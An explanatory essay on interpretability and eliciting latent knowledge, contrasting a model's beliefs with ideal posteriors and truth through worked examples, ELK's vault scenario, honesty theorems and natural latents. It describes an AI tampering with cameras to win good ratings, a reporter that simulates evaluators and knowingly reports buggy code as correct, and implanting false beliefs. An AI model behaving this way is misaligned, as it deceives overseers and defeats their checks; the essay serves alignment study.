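# What a Mistaken or Limited Model Believes, and Why Interpretability Should Not Confuse It with the World

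## What a model believes, what the evidence supports and what is true

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its weights and its activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input). Much of the interest comes from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Someone who could tell what a system believes by examining it this way might predict what it will do next, or notice that it has information its users lack. But a system trained on data can be wrong about the world. Its internal variables then differ from the variables that produce what it observes, and researchers disagree about which set interpretability should recover.

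The systems discussed here are predictors, which are trained to assign probabilities to observations, given earlier observations and sometimes actions. A language model, for example, predicts text. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical predictor used to guard a diamond in a vault. It takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The footage is an observable, a quantity that the predictor receives or has to predict. Whether the diamond is still on its pedestal is a latent variable, which the predictor does not observe but uses to explain or predict the observables. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the latent variable changes but the footage looks the same.

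Whether something is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had knowingly seen it. It stopped being latent for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he found it with a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Two models can also use quite different latent variables and still make identical predictions about everything observable, which is the starting point of *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

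P is the true process, the probability distribution by which the world produces the observables. Q is the model distribution, which the predictor's computations express, whether or not it matches P. Training pushes Q towards the P that produced the training data.

### A wet street

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, and rain always wets the street. On dry days the street is wet 2% of the time, perhaps because someone has washed a car. A model trained on data from this town has learned these figures exactly. One morning its only observation is that the street is wet, and it has to infer whether it rained.

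It rains and the street is wet on 0.3 of all days. The street is wet without rain on 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 of all days. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability of rain given a wet street is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.014), or about 0.96.

Somebody then moves the model, unchanged, to a second town. Rain is just as common there, but sprinklers wet the street on half of the dry days. A wet street without rain now occurs on 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of all days, so the probability of rain given a wet street is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), about 0.46. Nothing in the model's input reflects this difference, so it still computes 0.96. It did not rain on the day in question.

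That makes three separate quantities. The true value of the latent variable is "no rain". The ideal posterior, which is the probability that the true process gives to a latent variable after the available observations, is 0.46. The model's belief, the probability that the predictor itself gives to the latent variable and acts on, is 0.96. ("Belief" in this sense is a technical term, and carries no claim that the model has a mind.)

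The standard measures of a predictor's quality pick up different parts of this. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q lies from P, as the average penalty for using Q to predict outcomes that P produces:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

In the first town, the street is wet on 31.4% of days and the model predicts 31.4%, so the divergence is zero. In the second, the street is wet on 65% of days but the model still predicts 31.4%, so the divergence is about 0.34 bits a day.

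Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. The model's 0.96 was calibrated in the first town but is much too high in the second, where rain accounts for only 46% of wet streets. Calibration alone is a weak test, though, because a forecaster who ignored the street and announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be calibrated in both towns.

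Beliefs are coherent if they obey logic and the axioms of probability. The model's beliefs are fully coherent. It assigns 0.96 to rain and 0.04 to no rain, which add up to one, and it reached them by correctly applying Bayes' rule. No check of its internal consistency would therefore reveal that anything was wrong.

Even with the right figures for the town, the wet-street model would have been close to a coin toss, and its figures are wrong as well. Friedl and colleagues illustrate these two problems separately with two football referees. One has linesmen who are right 99% of the time, trusts them accordingly, and one day repeats a mistaken call. His belief matched the ideal posterior, but he was unlucky. The other has linesmen who are always right, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them, so he discounts an accurate report and disallows a good goal. The evidence he had settled the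 matter, but his model of the linesmen kept him from using it. Both referees are honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because each reports what his own model makes most probable, but neither is truthful, because what he reports is false.

### Which number predicts what the model does

Suppose the model decides when to water a public garden that the street sprinklers do not reach. Skipping a watering after a dry day kills plants, a loss of five units, and watering after rain wastes water, a loss of one unit. If the model minimises expected loss, it skips watering whenever its probability of rain exceeds 5/6, about 0.83.

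At 0.96, the model's expected loss is 0.04 × 5, or about 0.2, for skipping and 0.96 for watering, so it skips. An observer who used the ideal posterior would calculate an expected loss of 0.54 × 5 = 2.7 for skipping and 0.46 for watering, and would predict that the model waters the garden. An observer who knew that the day had been dry would predict the same. Both would be wrong because they relied on information that plays no part in the model's decision.

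An engineer still needs the 0.46 to decide whether to keep using this model in this garden, since it shows that skipping watering on wet-street days will lose 2.7 units on average, not the 0.2 the model predicts. Today's lack of rain determines what happens to the plants today, but it is weak evidence of how good the model is, because on a wet-street day when rain did fall, the mistaken 0.96 would have looked better than the correct 0.46.

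Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make the same separation in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the AI's internal model, and the AI chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. A separate model describes the environment, and they see no reason in principle to expect the two models to match.

An observer can sometimes infer the 0.96 from behaviour, without examining the model's internals. But if the penalty for dead plants is only half a unit, the threshold falls to one third. Both 0.96 and 0.46 lie above it, so watching the model skip a watering would not reveal which number it held. Bellot and colleagues give a more worrying case, a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on its patients. They write down two internal models that agree on everything observable in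 training. The AI then encounters patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Under one internal model, the second treatment now averages 0.8 and the first 0.2; under the other, the first averages 0.8 and the second 0.4. An observer cannot tell from the training record which treatment the AI will choose.

Knowing what a model believes is not enough to predict what it will do, either. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a language model trying to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as one trying to tell the truth, yet would behave quite differently. In the garden example, too, the observer needed to know the costs as well as the 0.96.

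### How the three get run together

Researchers usually look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. That quantity could be whether it rained, the ideal posterior, or the number the model acts on. In the first town, the ideal posterior and the model's belief are both 0.96 whenever the street is wet, so no amount of data from that town would show which of the two a probe had found.

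In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a process with hidden states that they had specified themselves. They could therefore compute the exact posterior over those states after every sequence, and they used linear regression to find it in the activations. They call this posterior the "belief state", while this report calls it the ideal posterior. The looser name does little harm in their setting, because the network was trained on the process that defined the posterior and learned to predict it well. If such a network were moved to a different process, one would need to specify whether "belief state" meant the network's own belief or the ideal posterior for the new process.

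With large language models, researchers tend instead to confuse what the model believes with what is true. Nobody can write down the process that produced the internet's text, so researchers can't compute the ideal posterior, and they use sentences that they know to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this as a place to start. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training data, but rejected the idea for practical purposes because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. That is reasonable, but a probe trained on true and false sentences is trained to predict what is true, and it may not have found what the model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

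Language models sometimes believe false things, in some cases because researchers intended them to. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in language models, by prompting or by further training on synthetic documents, and then applied standard truth probes. On these probes, the implanted falsehoods resembled known truths more than known falsehoods.

### Four ways for a model to go wrong

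In the sprinkler town, the model's only problem was unrepresentative data. It learned its figures in one place and had to use them in another.

A model can also be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true process. Suppose the model trains on long runs of days from both towns in equal amounts, but its design treats each day as unrelated to the last. The best it can do is average the two rates at which dry days have wet streets, 2% and 50%, and use 26% for both towns. It then assigns rain a probability of 0.62 whenever the street is wet, in either town. A few weeks of street records would be enough to tell the towns apart, but this model cannot combine evidence across days, so more data of the same kind will not help.

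Too little computation has a similar effect on a model that could in principle have got the answer right. Bayesian updating processes a sequence one observation at a time, using each result to compute the next, whereas a transformer processes all the positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how this constraint changes the ideal update into one the architecture can carry out. Friedl and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that every agent makes the best possible use of its own model.

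Finally, a model's reasoning can be inconsistent, giving the same thing different probabilities depending on how one asks. The wet-street model might give rain a probability of 0.96 and, through a different computation, give a dry day 0.4. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found this kind of pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. As a user kept sending follow-up messages, the confidence the model stated in words fell, while the probability it gave to its own answer often rose on the same turns. It is not obvious that such a model has a single probability, like 0.96, to find.

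### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should recover, and there are three main positions. One grew out of a problem set by Christiano and colleagues, which is how to get a predictor to report what it itself "knows". On this view, the target is the model's own variables, including its errors. Others expect good predictors of the same world to arrive at largely the same latent variables, so that finding the model's variables is nearly the same as finding the world's. Wentworth and Lorell have proved that, under certain conditions, one model's latent variables must translate into another's. The sceptical position is that a network may contain no single set of beliefs to recover, a possibility that Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly leave open for language models.

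## The view that the model's own variables are the target

In the garden example, the model's mistaken value of 0.96 predicted that it would skip watering. Anyone who wants to foresee a system's errors therefore needs to know the beliefs that produce them, even when those beliefs are false.

Telling a lie from a mistake also requires looking at the model's own variables. Suppose an AI system in charge of a vault reports that the diamond inside is safe when it is gone. If the system's internal variables also place the diamond on its pedestal, the system has made a mistake, and better cameras or more training data might prevent the next one. If they place the diamond in a thief's bag, the report contradicts them, and better cameras won't help. A lie in the ordinary sense would also have to be an attempt to mislead someone. A tool that recovered only the truth would return "gone" in both cases,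 so it could not tell them apart.

### The vault and its two reporters

The vault, called the SmartVault, is the running example in Christiano and colleagues' report for the Alignment Research Center. Its owner does not know how to work all its sensors and actuators, so an AI searches over possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, the predictor forecasts the camera footage, and a model of human judgement rates that footage. The AI then carries out the sequence with the best rating. Stopping the thief produces good footage, but so does tampering with the camera.

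If the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, its computation must somewhere take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train the reporter only on episodes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, so they have to hope that it stays accurate on episodes that nobody can follow.

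To see how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the footage so far and the proposed actions at their known values, computes a joint probability distribution over everything else, and reads its forecast from the result. The people who supply the training answers also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, representing what occupies it, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

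A reporter could work in two ways. The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It looks through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude from them. The table compares their answers in five episodes.

| Episode | Truth | Predictor's variable | Direct translator | Human simulator |
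|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a clumsy thief | present | present | present | present |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| The AI's plan swaps in a perfect fake | gone | gone | gone | present |
| A thief's trick fools the predictor too | gone | present | present | present |
| The predictor wrongly infers a swap | present | gone | gone | present |

The two reporters agree on episodes in the training data like the clumsy thief and the open theft, so their training scores are identical. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. But it fails when the AI's own plan involves a convincing fake, which is the case the developers built the reporter to catch.

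When the predictor wrongly infers a swap, however, the direct translator's answer is false and the human simulator's is true. Anyone who takes the model's variables as the target has to accept this. The false answer is still useful, because it shows that the AI is about to act as though someone had stolen the diamond.

In some settings it is clear what a direct translator should do. Christiano and colleagues restate the problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. To answer whether a certain object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probability that the predictor gives to every history of the grid in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. That total is the model's belief, and one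 can compute it even if the predictor's probabilities match the world poorly.

### Predictors that are mistaken, messy or inconsistent

Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only if it gives an answer when the model unambiguously "knows" that another is better, so errors that come from the predictor's ignorance don't count. They expect that human operators will sometimes think of a trick that fools the AI, and that training will then penalize the direct translator for accurately reporting the AI's mistaken belief. Both the direct translator and the human simulator could give wrong answers about an encrypted message, since neither could work out its contents in a reasonable time.

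They don't define knowledge, but they describe signs that a model has it. The question should be about something definite in the world. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track that thing, and this should partly explain why the model predicts well. In the case at hand, the model should also be doing better because the answer its reporter fails to give is right.

That last condition makes the standard narrower than the view it usually illustrates. A false belief is not knowledge, so a reporter that replaced the predictor's false beliefs with the truth would still meet the standard. Predicting the system's errors requires a direct translator, which reports the predictor's beliefs whether or not they are true.

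The tracking condition suggests how to read a false belief. We can interpret a feature from the many occasions when it follows the diamond, then apply that interpretation when the feature is wrong. The wet-street model's variable counts as a belief about rain in the sprinkler town because it tracked rain well in the first town. This won't work for something the model has misunderstood from the start, because no feature has a good record of tracking it. Christiano and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they describe direct translation as two steps, from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the human's variables. The first step is impossible if a variable corresponds to nothing real.

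Christiano and colleagues also discuss the reverse case, in which people have the mistaken model. An AI attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests at a party fall ill with flu, they would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner targeted the guests instead, the AI should answer that there was no miasma. But they would not judge a method by this example, because the idea of miasma is too vague to determine the right answers.

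According to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", any real predictor will probably mix simple heuristics, deduction, learning on the fly and different models for different situations. The report uses a Bayes net as a test case because a sound method shouldn't fail just because the predictor happens to be tidy. It suggests that mess would, if anything, make honest reporting harder, although it might delay the problem. As a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might keep working until a messy network had a trillion, since most of those parameters would not belong to any single model. The report's greatest worry is a predictor whose concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours, and which might reason directly from a tangle of correlations. It is hard to say what a direct translator would translate in such a predictor.

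Christiano and colleagues' proposals about inconsistency concern the reporter's answers rather than the predictor's beliefs. In one example, the AI repeatedly accesses a memory location, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. Given that action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault successfully defends the diamond at 1%, and treats the two as independent. People put each at about 1%. The predicted footage shows a diamond about half the time, and the human simulator explains this using people's odds, so it reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but almost never both. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters for suspicious correlations of this kind.

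The check works here because the predictor's probabilities are coherent. If they were inconsistent, a faithful translation would have the same inconsistencies, and a general penalty on inconsistent answers would push training away from the faithful reporter.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable, one for an agent's decisions and one for the utility, or reward, it receives. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it.

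The main example is an AI that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, so the developers cannot reward an answer about sunshine for being correct.

One diagram, M*, describes the real environment, and another, Mᴬ, is the agent's subjective representation of it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the two contain the same variables and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, given the agent's observations o,

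Prᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where Prᴬ is the probability according to Mᴬ. An honest agent, in other words, gives its own best guess.

In the sprinkler town, the wet-street model's honest answer is "rain", though the truthful answer is "no rain". A model that gave rain a probability of 0.7 would also honestly answer "rain", but it would still water the garden, because it skips watering only when that probability is above 0.83. An honest answer in this sense therefore gives less information than the belief behind it, sometimes too little to predict what the model does.

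Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent has enough information and is capable enough. The agent has enough information when, in the real environment, whatever it observes leaves only one possible value for the variable. A wet street doesn't meet this condition, since even in the first town, where the model's figures are exactly right, its honest answer of "rain" is false on about 4% of wet-street days.

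Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected utility that an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. The agent's regret has to stay below some small amount δ across a wide range of changes to its environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the co-authors, guarantees that every probability in such an agent's model is within some multiple of δ of the true one. Friedl and colleagues show that the resulting errors in the posterior are also proportional to δ. The ideal posterior for the true value is 1, so the agent gives that value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. Once Cδ is below one half, the agent's best guess is the true value, so if it answers honestly, its answer is also true.

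The result covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, and the decision does not affect the reward by changing anything else in the environment. Answering questions about the weather meets these conditions, but running a vault does not, because the AI's actions can move the diamond. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases.

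### Why not aim at the truth directly?

One objection to this view is that someone guarding a diamond wants to know where it is and cares little about the model's opinion for its own sake. The objection loses its force when honestly reporting the model's beliefs also means reporting the truth. But that requires an agent that performs well under every relevant change, which excludes cases like the wet-street model in the sprinkler town. When a model can still be wrong, a user might reasonably prefer a reporter that aims at the truth and ignores the model's beliefs.

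The difficulty is finding out the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to extend human science until people can answer every question themselves. They suspect that this could take far more computation than training the predictor, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may produce some kinds of knowledge with less computation than science does. For example, training a powerful model to predict a protein's shape might take much less computation than training one to explain why the protein folds that way. The predictor's belief may then be the best evidence about the world that people can practically get.

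The objection is right that a model's beliefs are only evidence about the world, so users will want to check them independently. But they can do that only if they know what the model believes, and a reporter that merged the model's beliefs with the facts would hide any difference between them.

### What training on behaviour cannot guarantee

If developers could reward true answers, they would encourage honesty even in an agent that is often wrong, because the agent's best guess is also the answer it expects to earn the most reward. In practice, developers reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that reproduces these judgements an "evaluation simulator", a generalisation of the human simulator.

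If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises its reward will repeat them, and so be dishonest. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that is always right during training but makes mistakes under some other conditions. They prove that training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the training strategy does not favour any robustly capable agent over another. A robustly capable agent is one that behaves optimally under every training condition.

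The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and agreeing with the evaluator. During training, exactly the same answers satisfy both. An agent with an entirely correct model of the world could aim to agree with the evaluator everywhere. It would perform perfectly in training, so an indifferent strategy may select it. When the evaluator is wrong, the agent would give the evaluator's answer even though it knows the true one. For example, an engineer might always judge simple code correctly. An agent trained on her judgements could later recognise a bug too subtle for her to notice and still report that the code is correct.

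Much of this follows from the definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either, so it might produce the bad one. Real training procedures favour some networks over others that behave identically on the training data, and the theorem does not establish whether this bias helps honesty. It also does not give a probability for the bad outcome. It does rule out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, so developers who want a guarantee need to know something about the network's internals or about which networks training tends to produce.

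Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make optimal use of their world models, so an agent's model and observations determine what it believes. Suppose instead that the wet-street model had the correct figures for the sprinkler town but miscalculated the probability of rain as 0.9 and acted on that. Its world model implies 0.46, so by their definition its honest answer would be "no rain". But it would skip watering as if it had rained, and an observer would need the miscalculated 0.9 to predict this.

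### Fitting a translation to the answers

Christiano and colleagues had already looked for features of a reporter's internal computation that would favour the direct translator. Simplicity is one candidate, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translation gets more complicated as the predictor does. In the Game of Life, the translator has to specify the cells that make up each object, and for large enough objects this could take longer to describe than the human's rules for how those objects behave.

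They also tried penalising reporters that depend on the finished footage, which the predictor computes last. But a thief might rig the camera to show a safe diamond, and only then decide whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a bad reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and answer "safe" without using the footage.

A further objection is that even a reporter that does translate from the predictor's internal states can match every training answer without capturing what those states represent. Suppose twenty training episodes each leave a different pattern of activity in the network, and the teacher says the diamond is present in twelve of them. If we define "the diamond is present" as "the pattern is one of these twelve", all twenty of the teacher's answers are true under that definition, whatever the patterns represent and even if the teacher got some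 of them wrong.

More episodes and a penalty on complexity would eliminate a dictionary as crude as that. But a translator could still work out what the teacher would say and then construct a dictionary that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, so finding one is not enough. A useful translator needs the intended interpretation, in which "diamond" refers to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds.

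According to this argument, the problem then becomes either automating science or automating interpretability research. In the first case, developers would require the reporter's answers to match reality, so it would have to discover what is happening in the vault, including whatever the predictor has got wrong. Its answers would no longer reveal what the predictor believes. In the second case, the reporter would find the intended interpretation by studying how the network works. The logician favours interpretability and suggests training the reporter on the judgements of specialists who have analysed parts of the network. Such a reporter would also learn the specialists' systematic errors.

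Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, in the hardest cases, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for. They propose, among other remedies, penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator might test whether the 38th and 187th variables in its predictor are equal, and would produce gibberish if connected to another predictor, whereas a human simulator needs only the actions and the footage. But a human simulator could escape the penalty by memorising what its predictor looks like and answering nonsense whenever it is connected to a different one.

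Their signs of knowledge work better against the dictionary of twelve patterns. The predictor doesn't use membership in the twelve to forecast the footage, so membership doesn't help explain why the predictor does well. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it does so by appealing to how the network works, which is the interpretability approach. Christiano and colleagues see interpretability and training a reporter as closely related. They also concede that they cannot say precisely what a correct translation should do, or why one should always exist.

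## The view that good predictors come to share the world's variables

If good predictors of the same world end up with much the same latent variables, there should usually be a correct translation between a model's variables and ours. If the shared variables include the world's own, then the better a model predicts, the less it matters whether researchers look for what the model believes or for what is true.

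Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a model shares the world's variables. In the sprinkler town, where the street is wet on 65% of days, one model might have rain on 30% of days and sprinklers on half of the dry ones. Another might have rain on 65% of days and no sprinklers. Both predict wet streets equally well, but when the street is wet, the first gives rain a probability of 0.46 and the second gives it a probability of 1. The case for convergence therefore needs conditions beyond accuracy, and Wentworth and Lorell have worked out some that would be enough.

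### Natural latents

Their theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, two parts of what the agents observe. Wentworth and Lorell call this agreement on observables. The models can disagree about everything else, including their latent variables, but each agent's latents must fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

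She can have that guarantee if Λ meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Pr(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = Pr(X₁ | Λ) × Pr(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observable is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X. In practice it will rarely be exactly zero, so the approximate version of the theorem allows values up to a small number ε.

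A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk carries no information about the motion in the other.

Bob can't avoid encoding Alice's variable if he uses a latent M that mediates between the two chunks. Suppose that, given some value of M, the gas were still equally likely to be hot or cold. X₁ and X₂ would then each indicate "hot" half the time. Because M mediates, the chunks are independent given M, so a quarter of the time X₁ would indicate "hot" while X₂ indicated "cold". Redundancy rules that out, because both chunks always give the same temperature. So the value of M must already determine whether the gas is hot. In general, any variable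 that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every variable that can be read from either chunk alone.

Wentworth and Lorell give an approximate example using a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is only approximately redundant, because a nearly fair coin might favour heads in one batch and tails in the other. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then implies that the bias very nearly determines the majority side.

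Alice's conditions are also necessary. X₁ is a mediator, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. The same holds for X₂, so Bob could use either one as his latent. If Alice wants Λ to be a function of Bob's latent whatever he chooses, Λ has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. She has already assumed mediation, so Λ must be a natural latent.

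*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a person who models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a neural network that predicts the same numbers in some complicated way. If a researcher finds activations that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If she can estimate activations from either hundred alone, the bias must approximately determine them, although they might encode only part of it, such as how often the die shows a one or a two. Activations that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias, up to a small error. The person and the network may have learned from different sources, and their predictions need to match only for these numbers.

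This improves on hoping that a translation exists, but the condition it depends on may not hold. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise independent. A network might also contain nothing that mediates between the observables.

An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's theory used a looser kind of redundancy, in which X₁ gives as much information about Λ as X₁ and X₂ together, but may still leave Λ uncertain. They call variables of this kind stochastic natural latents, and those in the theorem deterministic. Stochastic natural latents are more common but give a weaker guarantee of translation. When they published the new version, Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with an approximate deterministic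 one, which would have extended the stronger guarantee to every case the looser condition covers. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and now describe the problem as open. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on that proof, but it may not cover every case where the looser condition holds.

### Two models can agree and both be wrong

The theorem compares only two models, but one way to include the true process P is to put the world in Bob's place. Suppose Alice's predictions for X₁ and X₂ match the true process, and the variables that produce the observations fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Any natural latent in Alice's model is then a function of the world's variables. Small errors in her predictions need not invalidate this result. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Q satisfies a condition such as mediation exactly, and the KL divergence D(P‖Q) over the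 variables involved is at most ε bits, then P satisfies it to within ε bits. On this argument, the model's variables approach the world's as its predictions improve.

But a model's predictions usually match the process that produced its training data, which may differ from the process that produces later data. Suppose two moisture sensors in the public garden each read "wet" on half of all days, and throughout training they always agree. Under Q, their shared reading is an exact natural latent, because either sensor reveals it and, once it is known, neither sensor provides further information about the other. If another model makes the same predictions and has a latent variable that explains why the sensors agree, that variable must determine the shared reading.

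In the world where the models have to work, the sensors agree only 70% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. Knowing one reading now leaves

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

of uncertainty about the other, out of a possible 1 bit, so redundancy fails. Nor can some other variable take over as an exact natural latent. All four combinations of readings now occur, so the only thing anyone could read with certainty from both sensors is something that never changes. A constant cannot explain why the sensors still agree more often than not.

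The two models still agree perfectly. A researcher could translate one's variables into the other's without loss, and would find the same mistaken variable in both. She would have to compare their predictions with new readings to discover the mistake. A real network would probably assign some probability to disagreement, but even if it assigned 1%, its KL divergence from the new process would be about 1.1 bits a day, which anyone scoring its predictions would notice.

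### Agents that cope with changed conditions

This example depends on the models never having faced a changed world. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem, which Friedl and colleagues used to show when honest answers are also true, applies to agents that have faced such changes. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from its choices, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. They conclude that such an agent must have learned a causal model.

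The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. As a simplified case, suppose an agent waters the garden without seeing the street, in a town where it rains on 30% of days. With the same costs as before, it should skip watering only if the probability of rain exceeds 5/6. Now suppose someone can guarantee rain on a randomly chosen fraction q of days, and the agent adjusts to each value of q. It should start skipping when

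q + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 5/6,

which happens at about q = 0.76. An observer who knows the costs and sees the agent switch at 0.76 can work backwards to the 30%. Repeating this with changes to other variables gives the rest of the probabilities and the arrows between variables. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model.

The theorem is useful here because, unlike the natural latent theorem, it compares the agent with the true process. It also gives a reason why a capable system might have accurate beliefs about things that never appear in its reward. But the agent has to adjust its policy to each change, a strict requirement that the wet-street model could not meet. The proof also starts from a list of variables that someone can change. It shows that the agent's choices determine the probabilities for those variables, but not where a network represents them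 or whether it represents each one separately.

### Recovering the variables themselves

A more recent theorem, from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero's *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), starts without such a list. It concerns when a network trained on raw observations will recover the variables that produced them. LeJEPA trains an encoder, a network that turns an observation such as an image into a list of numbers. The training uses pairs of related observations, such as two frames of the same video, and pushes the encoder to give both members of a pair similar numbers. The encoder could achieve that by giving every observation the same numbers, so training also pushes the numbers, taken over the whole dataset, towards a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with the same spread in every direction). LeJEPA does not assign probabilities to observations, so it is not quite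 a predictor of the kind discussed so far, but the same question applies about which variables it will represent.

The theorem assumes that the world has N latent variables, z, and that some unknown function turns them into what the encoder receives. The latents are independent of one another and have the same distribution in both observations of a pair. Between the two, each latent changes by a predictable amount plus independent noise. In the Gaussian case, where each latent follows a bell curve, the change is

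z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two observations. Klindt and colleagues prove that an encoder with N outputs that reaches the lowest possible training loss must output Rz, where R is a rotation or reflection. In other words, it recovers the world's latent variables, although any one of its outputs may be a blend of several of them.

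An encoder that distorts the latents nonlinearly has a higher loss because it gives less similar numbers to the two members of a pair. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the correlations of these parts across a pair are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.81 and the cubic part about 0.73.

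Klindt and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for Gaussian latents and, among worlds that meet their other assumptions, for no other distribution. If training falls slightly short of the optimum, recovery worsens gradually, but this result also assumes Gaussian latents. They argue that the variables relevant to a task are often sums of many small effects, which tend towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. They concede that nobody can establish from observations alone whether the real latents are Gaussian.

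In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout of the encoder's output explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true latents, with up to 2,048 of them. Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the readout explained up to 95% of the variance. When the images came from the arm's movements under a trained policy, the readout never explained more than 50% overall. With pairs of consecutive frames, it recovered one joint angle moderately well and the other not at all.

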